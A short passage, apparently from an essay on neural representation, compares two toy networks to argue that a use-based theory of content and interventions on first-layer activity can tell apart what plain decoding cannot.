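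A theory based on use treats the two networks differently. In network B, (1, −1) leads to the response that is right when there is an animal, and if training favoured the response for that reason, the activation represents an animal. In network A, the same activation has the same effect as silence. If silence in that network has the function of indicating that no animal is present, (1, −1) is a mistake rather than an ambiguous signal.

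Decoding only the first layer would give identical results for the two networks. Changing that layer's activity from (0, 0) to (1, −1) would distinguish them, because the output would stay at 0 in network A and rise to 1 in network B.
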